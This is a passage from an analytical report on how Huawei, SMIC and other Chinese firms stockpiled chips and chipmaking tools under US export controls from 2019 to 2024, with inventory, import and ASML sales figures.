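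The loss of Google's apps from Huawei's phones in 2019 also contributed to the decline. Huawei's shipments outside China fell by 41 percent in the last quarter of 2020, according to Barrett. The effect of the chip shortage is clearer in China, where most of Google's apps were already banned. Huawei and Honor shipped 18.8 million phones there that quarter, down from 33.3 million a year earlier, according to Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* (2021). The whole market shrank by only 4 percent, and Oppo, Vivo, Apple and Xiaomi all sold more. Huawei still had processors in that quarter, the first full one after the cutoff, so it was probably rationing them or had run out of some other part.

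### When the processors ran out

Counterpoint's estimates of HiSilicon's share of the world's phone processors show the stock running down. The share fell from 16 percent in the second quarter of 2020 to 3 percent a year later, 0.4 percent in the second quarter of 2022 and zero in the third, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*. TechNode's *Huawei's chip company HiSilicon market share down to 0 in 2022 Q3* (2022) gives the share as zero in the second quarter, perhaps because it rounds down 0.4 percent.

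Phone makers shipped 1.34 billion phones in 2021, or about 335 million a quarter. If Counterpoint's shares refer to units, HiSilicon's 3 percent share in the second quarter of 2021, more than six months after the cutoff, was about 10 million processors. Huawei must therefore have stored many older or cheaper processors besides the Kirin 9000. If running out means using the last chip, the forecasts that Huawei would run out of phone chips in the first half of 2021 were about a year too early.

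The formula is easy to apply to the Kirin 9000 because TSMC could not deliver any more, so p was zero. Using 10 million chips in six months works out to about 1.7 million a month. At that rate, the lower guesses of 3 to 5 million would have lasted two or three months. If Huawei had used half as many each month, 10 million would have lasted a year. To make them last until the middle of 2022, it would have had to use fewer than half a million a month.

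Huawei did not have enough chips for its next flagship phones, the P50 and P50 Pro. It released them in 2021 with a special version of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 processor that lacked 5G, because it could get no more Kirin 9000s, according to PhoneArena. The half-year estimate was therefore a reasonable guide to when the stock would stop meeting Huawei's needs, though not to when Huawei would use its last chip.

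The formula treats u as constant, but a company that sees its stock shrinking can use less each month. HiSilicon's share fell by a factor of more than five in one year and more than seven in the next, whereas it would have held level until the chips ran out if Huawei had used its processors at a steady rate. Some of this decline may have come from losing customers rather than from rationing, but either would have made the remaining chips last longer.

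Huawei's phone business was never completely cut off from new chips, because US officials still licensed some less advanced ones. By late 2022 Huawei was making 4G phones with processors from Qualcomm and the Chinese company UNISOC, according to Asia Times. These chips kept Huawei in the phone business after its own processors ran out. But its best phones lacked 5G even though Huawei made 5G base stations, and Yu later recalled that "we didn't even have 5G [smartphones] ourselves".

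### A 2020 chip in a new laptop

The research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop, released in 2023, and found that TSMC had made its processor, the Kirin 9006C. Some industry experts had thought that SMIC made the chip on a 5 nm process, which would have been a major advance for a Chinese fab. The package dated from week 35 of 2020, the last full week of August, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*. That was about two weeks before deliveries to Huawei had to stop. TechInsights also found that the die was the same as the Kirin 9000's.

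It was unclear how Huawei got the three-year-old processor, and neither Huawei nor TSMC commented, according to Bloomberg's report on the teardown, carried by AJOT as *Huawei teardown shows 5nm chip made in Taiwan, not China*. The simplest explanation is that Huawei had stored it. If so, Counterpoint was wrong to conclude in 2022 that HiSilicon's inventory had run out. Its figures cover phone processors, so they would not have included a batch that Huawei kept for laptops.

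The laptop is still weak evidence of a large stock. Some online retailers advertised it as meeting China's data-security requirements for sensitive government bodies, and a product for that market may sell in small numbers. Sales of 10,000 a month for three years, for example, would use 360,000 chips, less than 4 percent of the estimated Kirin 9000 stock.

### Why the network business held up

Huawei's carrier revenue fell by 7 percent in 2021, from 302.6 to 281.5 billion yuan, according to its 2021 accounts, then rose to 284 billion in 2022. Enterprise revenue, which includes revenue from computing and cloud services sold to other businesses, grew in both years. For 2023 Huawei reported a different category, network infrastructure and related equipment, in which revenue grew by 2.3 percent, according to Asia Economy. By then the two years in Hu's forecast had passed, and revenue from Huawei's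 business customers had not collapsed as phone revenue had.

This is consistent with Guo's claim that the stock for networks was sufficient, but it doesn't show how long that stock lasted. Part of the revenue came from software and services, which use few new chips. Huawei was also replacing foreign parts with Chinese ones, and it could still buy some American chips. Intel confirmed to Caixin in September 2020 that it had a licence to supply Huawei, whose new server used Intel processors. By April 2021, US officials had approved licences for more than $100 billion of sales to Huawei and SMIC, including $61 billion for Huawei, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS. With some new supply still coming in, a moderate stock could have lasted for years.

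Huawei's accounts show that it did not have a two-year supply of everything it needed. At the end of 2020 it held raw materials worth 89.2 billion yuan, equal to about four months of the cost of the goods it sold in 2021. Even if goods for business customers made up only half of that cost and Huawei saved all its raw materials for them, the stock would have lasted less than nine months. Huawei could still have had two years' supply of the few chips that were hardest to replace, and bought other parts as it needed them.

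### Inventories after 2020

Because its phone sales fell, Huawei's stock was larger relative to its needs. The table shows balances at 31 December in billions of yuan, with the equivalent in months of that year's cost of inventories sold in brackets. The figures come from Huawei's 2021 accounts, *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and *2024 Annual Report*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
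| Raw materials | 89.2 (2.3) | 91.6 (4.4) | 87.7 (3.9) | 73.4 (3.1) | 73.3 (2.5) |
| Manufacturing work in progress | 24.9 (0.6) | 23.2 (1.1) | 28.8 (1.3) | 34.5 (1.5) | 55.2 (1.9) |
| All inventories | 167.3 (4.4) | 161.1 (7.7) | 162.9 (7.2) | 154.3 (6.5) | 179.0 (6.1) |
| Cost of inventories sold in the year | 460.0 | 250.9 | 271.4 | 282.7 | 350.0 |
| Write-downs in the year | 11.3 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 11.6 |

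Huawei's stock of raw materials barely changed in 2021, but it covered almost twice as many months because the company was selling so much less. Measured as before, with 2017 as a normal year, the excess grew from 59 billion yuan at the end of 2020 to about 75 billion a year later. It was still about 50 billion at the end of 2024.

These figures are weak evidence that the stockpile never ran out. At the end of 2022, when HiSilicon's processors had disappeared from Counterpoint's figures, Huawei still had 87.7 billion yuan of raw materials, most of which must have been something other than those processors. Some may have been parts left over from the rush of 2020, and much of it was probably newer stock, since Huawei had good reason to keep larger reserves of whatever it could still buy. Changes in what Huawei sells also make 2017 a poorer benchmark each year.

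Huawei was still paying for its earlier orders three years after the cutoff. At the end of 2023, it had set aside 6.6 billion yuan for losses on purchase agreements it could not cancel, down from 8.3 billion a year earlier. Huawei attributes these losses to both changes in demand and the US restrictions.

Huawei also began to pay suppliers much more in advance. These prepayments rose from 8.8 billion yuan at the end of 2020 to 47.4 billion at the end of 2022 and 52.0 billion at the end of 2023. Huawei doesn't name the suppliers, but it was plausibly paying to secure future production, as a company might once it could no longer rely on stockpiled chips. Its stock of raw materials fell by 14.2 billion yuan in 2023, the year it began selling phones with new processors made in a Chinese fab.

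### Whether the stock bought enough time

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, almost three years after the cutoff. SMIC made the die of the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, on its second-generation 7 nm process, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process*. The processor was therefore not old stock, although its markings are similar to those on chips in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021, and Huawei could again order 5G phone processors.

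The phone's memory chips came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the US sanctions and was investigating. Huawei had stockpiled SK Hynix memory before the cutoff, so these chips could have been three years old. Huawei could also have bought them later through someone else.

Barrett judged in March 2021 that the stockpiling had done little to help phone sales, and the next two years supported that view. HiSilicon's processors disappeared from Counterpoint's figures about a year before the Mate 60 Pro came out, and Huawei had needed Qualcomm's chips for its flagships well before that. Huawei would have needed about 59 million Kirin 9000 chips to use 1.7 million a month until August 2023, six times the highest estimate of its stock. It could not have bought that many at any price, because it had access to TSMC's 5 nm process only briefly.

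The evidence that the stockpile gave Huawei time comes more from the rest of the company than from its phone business. Huawei kept its carrier customers and raised its research spending from 141.9 billion yuan in 2020 to 164.7 billion in 2023. CSIS found no significant decline in the quality of HiSilicon's designs, so Huawei was ready to use SMIC's process when that process became good enough. Without stored chips for base stations and servers, Huawei might have lost network customers as well as phone buyers, along with much of the income that paid its engineers.

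The stock was only part of the reason for this. Licensed chips kept some products on sale, and Huawei made large gains from selling businesses, mainly Honor. SMIC had also been working on its second-generation 7 nm process since at least early 2020, and would probably have finished it even if Huawei had had no stockpile. The stock's most plausible effect was to keep the network business intact while SMIC caught up. It also slowed the decline of Huawei's phone business, but was far too small to keep that business at its 2019 level.

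New production replaced the stock but brought back only part of that business. Counterpoint found that Huawei gained market share in the third quarter of 2023, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Global Smartphone Market Reaches its Lowest Q3 Levels in a Decade* (2023). Huawei's consumer revenue grew by 38 percent in 2024, to 339 billion yuan, but was still 30 percent below the 2020 figure, which included Honor. Growth slowed to 1.6 percent in 2025.

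## Other Chinese firms build up chips and tools, 2019 to 2022

After 2019 other Chinese companies could see that the US government might treat them as it had treated Huawei, and by 2020 China was importing unusually large amounts of chips and fab tools. Stockpiling by these companies is harder to establish than stockpiling by Huawei, because many of them were expanding anyway, the pandemic was raising demand for electronics, and trade figures combine the purchases of many buyers.

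### Purchases from the United States

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, thinks the export controls are more likely than the Phase One trade deal of February 2020 to have caused China's heavy buying of US chips and fab tools that year. In the deal, China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of US goods and services over two years. The two governments published no target for chips and tools, so Bown estimated one by giving them the same share of the overall goods target as they had of US exports of the covered goods to China in 2017. He then spread the 2020 target evenly over the year, so China should have bought ten-twelfths of it by the end of October.

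Measured this way, China's purchases of chips and tools through October 2020 were higher relative to their target than its purchases of any other goods in the deal. An earlier Bloomberg analysis supports Bown's view that the deal was not the main cause, since it shows large purchases before the deal existed. Caixin's *China Hoards American Chips Amid Fears of Tech Cutoff* (2019) reports that China's imports of US chips and chipmaking machinery reached almost $1.7 billion in August 2019, the most since at least the start of 2017, and were close to that level again that October.

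But the same analysis found that these imports had risen strongly for three years, so the growth began before the ZTE ban of April 2018. Bown's target depends on 2017 trade, so a product whose sales to China grew in 2018 and 2019 started 2020 ahead of the rest. Some of the lead that Bown measured therefore probably came from ordinary growth in China's electronics and chip industries rather than stockpiling.

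China put retaliatory tariffs on nearly $100 billion of US exports in 2018 and 2019, but Bown notes that it deliberately spared integrated circuits and fab tools. The Phase One deal left the existing tariffs in place, so chips and tools would probably have sold better than many other US goods even if no Chinese company had been stockpiling.

Like other trade data, the comparison does not show who bought the goods, and it covers only goods shipped from the United States, which supplied few of China's chips directly. Bown's result is good evidence that the trade deal did not drive the purchases, but weaker evidence that Chinese firms were stockpiling.

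### Imports from all countries

Totals for all of China's imports avoid the last of these problems, but published figures differ because they cover different goods. Customs agencies classify goods using international codes. Code 8542 covers integrated circuits, which combine many components on one die. Code 8541 covers simpler devices, such as single transistors and diodes, along with LEDs and solar cells. Code 8486 covers fab tools and their parts, as well as machines that make flat-panel displays. Bown counts 8541 and 8542 as semiconductors and 8486 as equipment.

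The table gives the main totals in billions of dollars. The 2019 figures marked "implied" follow from the growth rates that Bloomberg published in Caixin's *China Stockpiles Chips and Chipmaking Machines to Resist U.S* (2021). The other 2019 chip total comes from Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by Barrett (2020), in *China will spend $300 billion on semiconductor imports*. The narrower 2020 total comes from Global Times, and the toolmakers' sales from South China Morning Post's *Is China a sucker for spending billions on foreign semiconductor equipment?*

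| Series | 2019 | 2020 | Goods covered | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip imports, Bloomberg | About 333 (implied) | Almost 380 | Codes not stated; probably 8541 and 8542 | Caixin |
| Chip imports, Wei | 301 | Over 300 (forecast) | "Semiconductors"; probably 8542 | Barrett |
| Integrated circuit imports | | Over 350 | Integrated circuits | Global Times |
| Tool imports, Bloomberg | About 27 (implied) | Almost 32 | Codes not stated; probably 8486 | Caixin |
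| Toolmakers' sales to China | 13.4 | 18.1 (forecast) | Equipment makers' own sales, not customs data | South China Morning Post |

Bloomberg's chip total for 2020 is almost $30 billion higher than the total for integrated circuits. The simpler devices under code 8541 could account for the difference. The gap between the two series for chipmaking tools is much larger. The lower series comes from SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, and the higher one comes from customs data. Display machinery, spare parts and used machines could explain why the customs figure is higher. Growth in 2020 was 20 percent in the customs data and 35 percent in SEMI's.

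Bloomberg's figures imply that China's chip imports grew by about $47 billion in 2020. Huawei's stock of raw materials grew by about $4.5 billion that year, so even if all of that growth was in imported chips, it would explain only about a tenth of the increase. Other companies' stockpiling could explain some of the rest, but so could the pandemic. Caixin reports that global demand for computers and home-working equipment also drove the purchases, and that Chinese factories put a large portion of the imported chips into devices for export.

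The number of chips imported is no more informative. According to Global Times, China imported about 543.5 billion integrated circuits in 2020. Their average price was roughly 64 cents, so most must have been cheap parts, and the scarce processors that firms had most reason to hoard would barely affect the count.

Global Times also quoted Xiang Ligang, who runs an industry group in Beijing, as saying that companies like Huawei had stockpiled chips in a year of "a certain amount of panic". Analysts told the newspaper that this would not last long, but that imports of chipmaking machines might continue to grow as China expanded its own production. Later trade figures don't show steady growth in these imports. China imported $2.4 billion of the machines in October 2022, according to *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders* (Cao, 2023), slightly less than the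 monthly average of about $2.7 billion in 2020. One month is weak evidence about a whole year, especially the month in which the United States introduced its rules for all of China, but it suggests that the much larger surge of 2023 started from a level no higher than that of 2020.

### SMIC's spending before and after its listing

SMIC, a large buyer of chipmaking tools, had some warning before the US added it to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 September that US officials were considering controls on the company. On 25 September the Commerce Department wrote to the US chip industry that exports to SMIC could "pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use", according to media reports cited by Fortune (2020). Suppliers of certain equipment would need licences. SMIC confirmed the letter on 4 October and said that it also applied to some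 parts and raw materials, according to its *Annual Report 2020*.

SMIC's payments for buildings, machines and other long-lived assets nearly tripled in 2020 and exceeded its revenue for the year. The table gives both in billions of dollars.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments for long-lived assets | 1.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Revenue | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
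| Payments as a share of revenue | 60% | 136% | 80% | 86% |

SMIC's quarterly figures fit a rush to buy. Its capital spending was $2.28 billion in the third quarter of 2020 and $1.33 billion in the fourth, according to SMM's *SMIC's fourth quarter profit increased by 202.1%*. The total for the year was $5.7 billion, so it spent about $2.1 billion in the first half. SMIC therefore spent more from July to September, mostly before the Commerce Department's letter, than in the previous six months.

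But SMIC had also raised a great deal of money in 2020. It listed shares in Shanghai in July, and its financing that year brought in $12.7 billion after repayments. In May, state-backed investment funds had agreed to put another $2.25 billion into its advanced fab in Shanghai. A company with that much new capital would have bought many tools even without a threat from Washington. SMIC attributes the spending to expansion at its fabs in Shanghai, Beijing and Tianjin. In 2020 it added capacity for 30,000 8-inch wafers a month in Tianjin and 20,000 12-inch wafers a month in Beijing, according to the February 2021 call in Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript*.

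The threat of controls may have affected when SMIC bought equipment more than how much it bought. SMIC had a plan to expand and the money to pay for it, and the threat gave it a reason to take delivery as early as possible. If SMIC put the machines to use, this would be front-running without stockpiling.

SMIC had not yet put all of these machines to use. At the end of 2020 it had $4.2 billion of construction in progress, which covers buildings and machines not yet ready for production. That was about a third of the value of its property, plant and equipment. The accounts do not separate machines being installed from machines in storage, and a company in the middle of a large expansion would have a high figure anyway. SMIC had also committed to buying another $2.0 billion of machinery, so it had not brought in everything it wanted before the listing. It had cut its spending plan for the year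 from $5.9 billion to $5.7 billion, mainly because the listing and transport problems had delayed some machines.

By the end of 2020, SMIC's most advanced production lines had reached their target capacity of 15,000 wafers a month. These lines make chips at 14 nm and below, which use non-planar transistors called FinFETs. They were short of orders by then, partly because SMIC had lost one of its biggest customers. SMIC did not name the customer, but Huawei is the obvious candidate, since the second product rule had taken effect in the previous quarter. SMIC told investors that any further FinFET expansion would require export licences. The machines it had bought early were therefore worth keeping even while partly idle, because it could not count on buying more.

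### Materials and spare parts

Evidence that SMIC stockpiled materials and spare parts is thinner. Its inventories equaled 89 days of production costs in the fourth quarter of 2020, or very roughly $800 million. Little of this was unsold output, since its stock of finished wafers had fallen by 29 percent to about six days of sales. The rest was raw materials, spare parts and wafers still in production. Because a wafer can take two or three months to pass through a fab, an 89-day inventory is not obviously abnormal for a chipmaker.

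A materials stockpile could be hard to notice in that figure because materials are cheap compared with machines. SMIC used $283 million of direct materials to make wafers in 2020, about a twentieth of its capital spending. Storing an extra year's supply would have accounted for about 32 of the 89 days. SMIC could easily have afforded such a reserve, and it reported that its payments for raw materials rose. But it shipped 13 percent more wafers than in 2019, so it would have needed more materials anyway.

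On the February 2021 call, an analyst asked what service and supplies SMIC was still getting from US companies. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said that the company and its suppliers were working hard to obtain licences, but declined to give details. When the analyst asked whether SMIC still needed licences to expand and to resolve bottlenecks in its older processes, Zhao said that it did.

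Some analysts had expected much more damage. In 2020 the electronics news site Evertiq carried a forecast that SMIC could keep its existing 12-inch lines running in the short run but would be unable to buy new equipment and expand. BIS adopted looser restrictions on SMIC's older processes than the forecast had assumed. SMIC spent $4.5 billion on expansion in 2021 and planned a record $5 billion for 2022, according to Pan (2022). It put most of the 2021 money into older processes. SMIC was not cut off from equipment for those processes, so buying machines early was more valuable for its advanced lines.

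### Other suppliers and used machines

A stockpile only gives a chipmaker time to find other suppliers, and some companies began looking before Washington restricted them. In September 2020, the memory maker YMTC and SMIC were both setting ambitious goals for testing Chinese and other non-US tools on their production lines, according to sources quoted in *SMIC to conduct production line trial while Yangtze Memory raises localization target* (Cheng and Li, 2020). Several other state-backed chipmakers were doing the same. YMTC had seen other companies restricted, but was not itself added to the Entity List until more than two years later.

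When a fab replaces one tool with another, engineers have to adjust the process to the new machine and check that the chips still work, and they may find that no Chinese machine is good enough for some steps. The same difficulty limits the value of stored machines. A South China Morning Post column questioned whether stockpiling tools made sense, because a fab also needs the right chemicals and gases and skilled people who know the production "recipes".

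Used machines offered a faster way to expand. Leasing companies and brokers buy tools that advanced chipmakers no longer need and resell them to makers of simpler chips. By early 2022 a buyer could get a used machine within about a month, while the wait for a new one had grown from a year to about 18 months, according to KrASIA's *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment*. The United States also had few restrictions on older machines.

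On 28 February 2021 the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that the average price of used chipmaking equipment had risen by 20 percent in a year, according to Jeong's *Used Semiconductor Equipment Prices Soar 20% in One Year*. Japanese dealers said that prices of core machines such as lithography systems had tripled. A source at a leasing company thought that nearly 90 percent of used machines were going to China, according to Asia Times. About a year later, industry sources told Nikkei that used lithography machines had doubled in price over two years and that some items cost five times as much as before. Some machines more than 20 years old were selling for what they had cost new.

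Prices rose in all of these reports, but by different amounts. If lithography prices had already tripled by February 2021, they should have more than doubled over the two years to early 2022, unless they fell in between. The dealers were probably describing different machines. The 90 percent estimate is one person's impression of the market, and a dealer with many Chinese customers could easily overestimate their share.

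The prices are also poor evidence of stockpiling. Most of the demand was for machines that process 200 mm (8-inch) wafers, which are used to make chips for cars, appliances and power electronics. Chipmakers everywhere wanted more capacity for such chips. World sales of new chipmaking equipment grew by 44 percent in 2021 to a record, according to SEMI figures in Tom's Hardware's *Prices of Used Semi Tools Soar as China Ups Investments*. Chinese firms had a commercial reason to pay high prices for machines that could start earning money within months. Fear of further controls may have made them more willing to pay, but buyers who urgently need a machine for production are unlikely to store it.

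### Whether hoarding caused the global chip shortage

The world was short of chips by the end of 2020, and the shortage worsened in 2021. By May 2021 buyers were waiting 18 weeks for chips, four weeks longer than at the previous peak. Car plants stood idle, and makers of refrigerators and washing machines could not fill orders. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, argued that Chinese buyers had contributed to the shortage by hoarding chips because they feared that US controls would keep tightening.

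Stockpiling could plausibly have worsened the chip shortage, because chipmakers were running out of spare capacity in 2020 and a chip in a warehouse is unavailable to anyone else. When capacity is short, a small amount of hoarding can do disproportionate harm, since a car maker that lacks one cheap chip can't finish the car. Stockpiling can also spread, because a company that sees its competitors building reserves has reason to build its own.

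Bown does not estimate how many chips Chinese firms hoarded, but Huawei's accounts give some idea of the scale. World chip sales were $412 billion in 2019, so the growth of Huawei's stock in 2020 was worth about 1 percent of a year's sales, even if all of it was chips. Other Chinese companies would add an unknown amount. If they and Huawei had stored the entire $47 billion increase in China's chip imports, that would have been about 11 percent of world sales. The true figure must have been far lower, because so many of these chips went into exported devices. Import totals also count some chips more than once, because chips cross borders for packaging. World trade in chips was $687 billion in 2019, far more than world sales.

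The timing also weakens the argument. Huawei had to stop taking deliveries in mid-September 2020, which let TSMC use the capacity for other customers, but waiting times kept getting longer for at least eight months. Only hoarding by other companies could have added to the shortage in that period, and the evidence for that is much weaker than for Huawei's hoarding.

The chips in shortest supply were also different from Huawei's best-documented purchases. In early 2021 SMIC's older lines were full, while its more advanced FinFET lines were underused. Zhao described a very big shortage of capacity for processes between 40 nm and 180 nm. Huawei's orders for 5 nm and 7 nm processors had occupied TSMC's advanced lines, which could not have relieved a shortage of much older types of chip. Huawei and others also bought many simpler parts, and those purchases would have competed more directly with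 the car makers.

Causes other than hoarding can explain most of the shortage. People working from home bought computers and other electronics. Car makers cut their chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a long slump, and by the time they realised their mistake, chipmakers were at full capacity. Cold weather in Texas, a drought in Taiwan, and an earthquake and a fire in Japan then slowed production.

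US policy also reduced supply in ways unrelated to hoarding. Bown points to the 25 percent tariff on Chinese chips, which took effect in July 2018. By 2020 the United States was buying half as many chips from China as before the trade war, and imports from elsewhere had not replaced them. The controls on SMIC may have had a similar effect. SMIC expected longer delivery times to delay most of its new equipment until the second half of 2021, and analysts had warned that its foreign customers might move their orders to other chipmakers, which also had no spare capacity.

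Waiting times are an imperfect measure of how many chips the world lacked, because a buyer who faces a long wait may order the same chips from two suppliers and later cancel one order. This double ordering lengthens the queue without increasing the number of chips that anyone uses or stores. A chipmaker looking at its order book in 2021 would have struggled to tell a Chinese firm that was stockpiling from a car maker that had ordered twice. Chinese hoarding probably made the shortage somewhat worse, especially in 2020, but the car makers' mistake and the pandemic better explain why it was so severe in 2021.

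## The surge in lithography and other tool imports, 2022 to 2024

China imported $7.2 billion of chipmaking tools from the Netherlands in 2023, up from $2.6 billion in 2022, and most of the increase was in ASML's lithography scanners. Many observers read the surge as stockpiling because Dutch controls on the best of those scanners took effect that September. The controls did give buyers a reason to buy early, but ASML was also delivering machines that Chinese customers had ordered in 2022, when it could not meet demand. Its sales to China rose by another 40 percent in 2024, when the controls were in full effect.

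### The surge month by month

China's imports of Dutch lithography machines were already growing in the first half of 2023. From January to July they totaled $2.58 billion, 64.8 percent more than in the same period of 2022, according to *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* (Shen, 2023). July imports alone were $626 million, nearly eight times as much as in July 2022.

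The table covers these imports through February 2024. The October and November figures come from South China Morning Post's *China’s imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*, the December figure from Business Standard's *China buys near-record $40 bn of chip making gear* (2024), and the 2024 figures from TrendForce's *China Imports 32 Lithography Systems in 2 Months* (2024). TrendForce also gives growth rates, which imply the values for January and February 2023.

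Lithography imports from the Netherlands in August and September must be estimated. *China imports of chipmaking equipment up 93%*, in China Economic Review, cites a Nikkei analysis showing that China's imports of all chipmaking tools rose 93 percent in the third quarter, to $8.7 billion. About 30 percent of these, or $2.6 billion, came from the Netherlands (TechNode, 2023). Subtracting July leaves about $2.0 billion for August and September together. *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* (Hsiao, 2024) puts the annual total at $7.2 billion, and subtracting the other ten months leaves $2.1 billion. Both estimates are slightly too high for lithography because they include some other Dutch tools.

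| Period | Scanners | Value ($ million) | Average price ($ million) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | | 107 (implied) | | TrendForce |
| February 2023 | | 189 (implied) | | TrendForce |
| March to June 2023 | | 1,660 (implied), or about 410 a month | | Shen; TrendForce |
| July 2023 | | 626 | | Shen |
| August and September 2023 | | About 2,000 (estimated), or 1,000 a month | | China Economic Review; TechNode |
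| October 2023 | 21 | 672.5 | 32.0 | South China Morning Post |
| November 2023 | 16 | 762.7 | 47.7 | South China Morning Post |
| December 2023 | | 1,100 | | Business Standard |
| January 2024 | 20 | 666 | 33.3 | TrendForce |
| February 2024 | 12 | 390 | 32.5 | TrendForce |

Imports peaked twice in 2023. They reached about $1 billion a month in August and September, around when the Dutch licensing rule took effect, and passed that level in December. That was the last month in which ASML had said its existing licences would let it deliver its best immersion scanners.

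The growth rates in the press exaggerate the surge because imports a year earlier had been weak. The 1,050 percent rise in November 2023 implies that imports in November 2022 were worth only $66 million, less than the price of one typical immersion scanner. Imports averaged about $224 million a month from January to July 2022. Imports in November 2023 were 3.4 times that average, still a large increase but much smaller than the year-on-year rise.

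### What the prices suggest about the models

The 16 scanners that China imported in November cost an average of $47.7 million each, about 50% more than October's average. The newspaper took the increase as a sign that Chinese firms were still getting more advanced systems.

ASML's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many. According to ASML (2025), it sold 125 immersion scanners in 2023, which brought in 41 percent of its €21.9 billion of system sales. That is about €72 million each, or $78 million at an exchange rate of $1.08. Its 271 simpler DUV scanners averaged about €12 million, or $13 million. If Chinese customers paid typical prices and n of the November scanners were immersion models, then

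78n + 13(16 - n) = 762.7

and n is about 8.5. So roughly half of the November scanners were probably immersion models. The same sum gives about six of the 21 in October, six of the 20 in January 2024 and four of the 12 in February.

The scanners cost about $30 million on average in early 2024, from which *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) inferred that most were for older processes. That is probably right for the number of machines, but by this estimate more than 70 percent of the money was spent on immersion scanners.

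An average price does not show which models were shipped. According to TrendForce (2024), the Dutch rule covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, while the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i could still be sold to all but certain advanced fabs. The November shipment could have contained either kind. If the older models cost less than the average immersion scanner, China received more immersion scanners than this estimate suggests.

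### Other tools and the 2024 record

Lithography accounted for about half the growth in China's tool imports in 2023. Hsiao's customs figures show the imports by type of machine, in billions of dollars.

| Type of tool | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography, mainly scanners | 2.55 | 7.10 | +179% |
| Step and repeat aligners, a simpler kind of lithography tool | 1.42 | 1.66 | +17% |
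| Chemical vapour deposition | 3.72 | 4.88 | +31% |
| Physical vapour deposition | 1.10 | 1.41 | +28% |
| Dry etching | 3.75 | 4.40 | +17% |
| Ion implantation | 1.06 | 1.33 | +25% |
| Heat treatment | 1.74 | 1.81 | +4% |
| Other | 3.37 | 4.83 | +43% |
| Total | 18.71 | 27.40 | +46% |

Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, puts the 2023 total at almost $40 billion, up only 14 percent. Its figures cover more goods than Hsiao's, which leave out machines that make blank wafers and flat-panel displays. If that is the whole difference, imports of those machines fell by nearly $4 billion while imports of tools for making chips rose by $8.7 billion. Chipmakers' buying therefore grew much faster than the wider total, which was still below the record of more than $41 billion that Quartz gives for 2021.

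China imported almost $26 billion of chipmaking tools from January to July 2024, more than in the same months of any earlier year, according to AJOT. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the purchases included more lower-end equipment than before. In July, Dutch exports of all goods to China passed $2 billion, the second-highest monthly total on record, according to TrendForce's *China’s Import of Chip Making Equipment Hit New High This Year* (2024).

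### ASML's sales to China

ASML did not foresee the surge. In January 2023 it expected to sell about €2.2 billion worth of systems to China that year, the same as in 2022, according to Shen. That was 14 percent of its 2022 system sales. It ended up selling €6.4 billion worth in 2023, nearly three times the forecast. Servicing and upgrades brought its sales to China to about €7.2 billion. That was 26.3 percent of ASML's total sales, according to the company's annual report, as quoted by TechPowerUp.

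The figures for sales to China in the next table are China's share of ASML's system sales in each quarter multiplied by the total. The shares come from TechNode for the first three quarters of 2023 and from Wccftech's *ASML, AMAT Among Firms That Sold Record $26 Billion Chip Equipment* (2024) for the next three. The sales totals come from ASML's results, except for the first two quarters of 2023. The second-quarter total comes from Techzine's *ASML sells huge amount of chip machines to China* (2024), and the first-quarter total is the annual total minus the other three quarters.

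| Quarter | System sales (€ billion) | China's share | Sales to China (€ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2023 | About 5.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Q2 2023 | 5.6 | 24% | 1.3 |
| Q3 2023 | 5.3 | 46% | 2.4 |
| Q4 2023 | 5.7 | 39% | 2.2 |
| Q1 2024 | 4.0 | 49% | 1.9 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.8 | 49% | 2.3 |
| Q3 2024 | 5.9 | 47% | 2.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 7.1 | 27% | 1.9 |

ASML's quarterly sales to China rose sixfold during 2023 and then stayed between €1.9 billion and €2.8 billion, totaling €8.9 billion for 2024. Press reports mostly quoted China's share of ASML's sales, which can mislead. The share rose from 39 to 49 percent in the first quarter of 2024 even though ASML sold less to China, because its sales to everyone else fell by about 40 percent. In the last quarter of 2024 the share dropped to 27 percent, but ASML sold about as much to China as it had in the first quarter.

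These figures fit the customs data well. ASML's 2023 sales of €6.4 billion (about $6.9 billion) were close to the $7.2 billion that China recorded for imports of all Dutch chipmaking tools.

### The other large toolmakers

Other toolmakers also sold much more to China. In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published sales figures obtained from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. The five companies sold $38 billion of tools and services to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of their combined revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

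ASML probably accounted for about $11 billion of the $38 billion, assuming its servicing in China was worth roughly €1 billion, as in 2023. That leaves about $27 billion for Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron, or around 40 percent of their combined revenue. Their sales to China had grown by more than a third since 2022. These figures are rough, partly because the companies' financial years end in different months.

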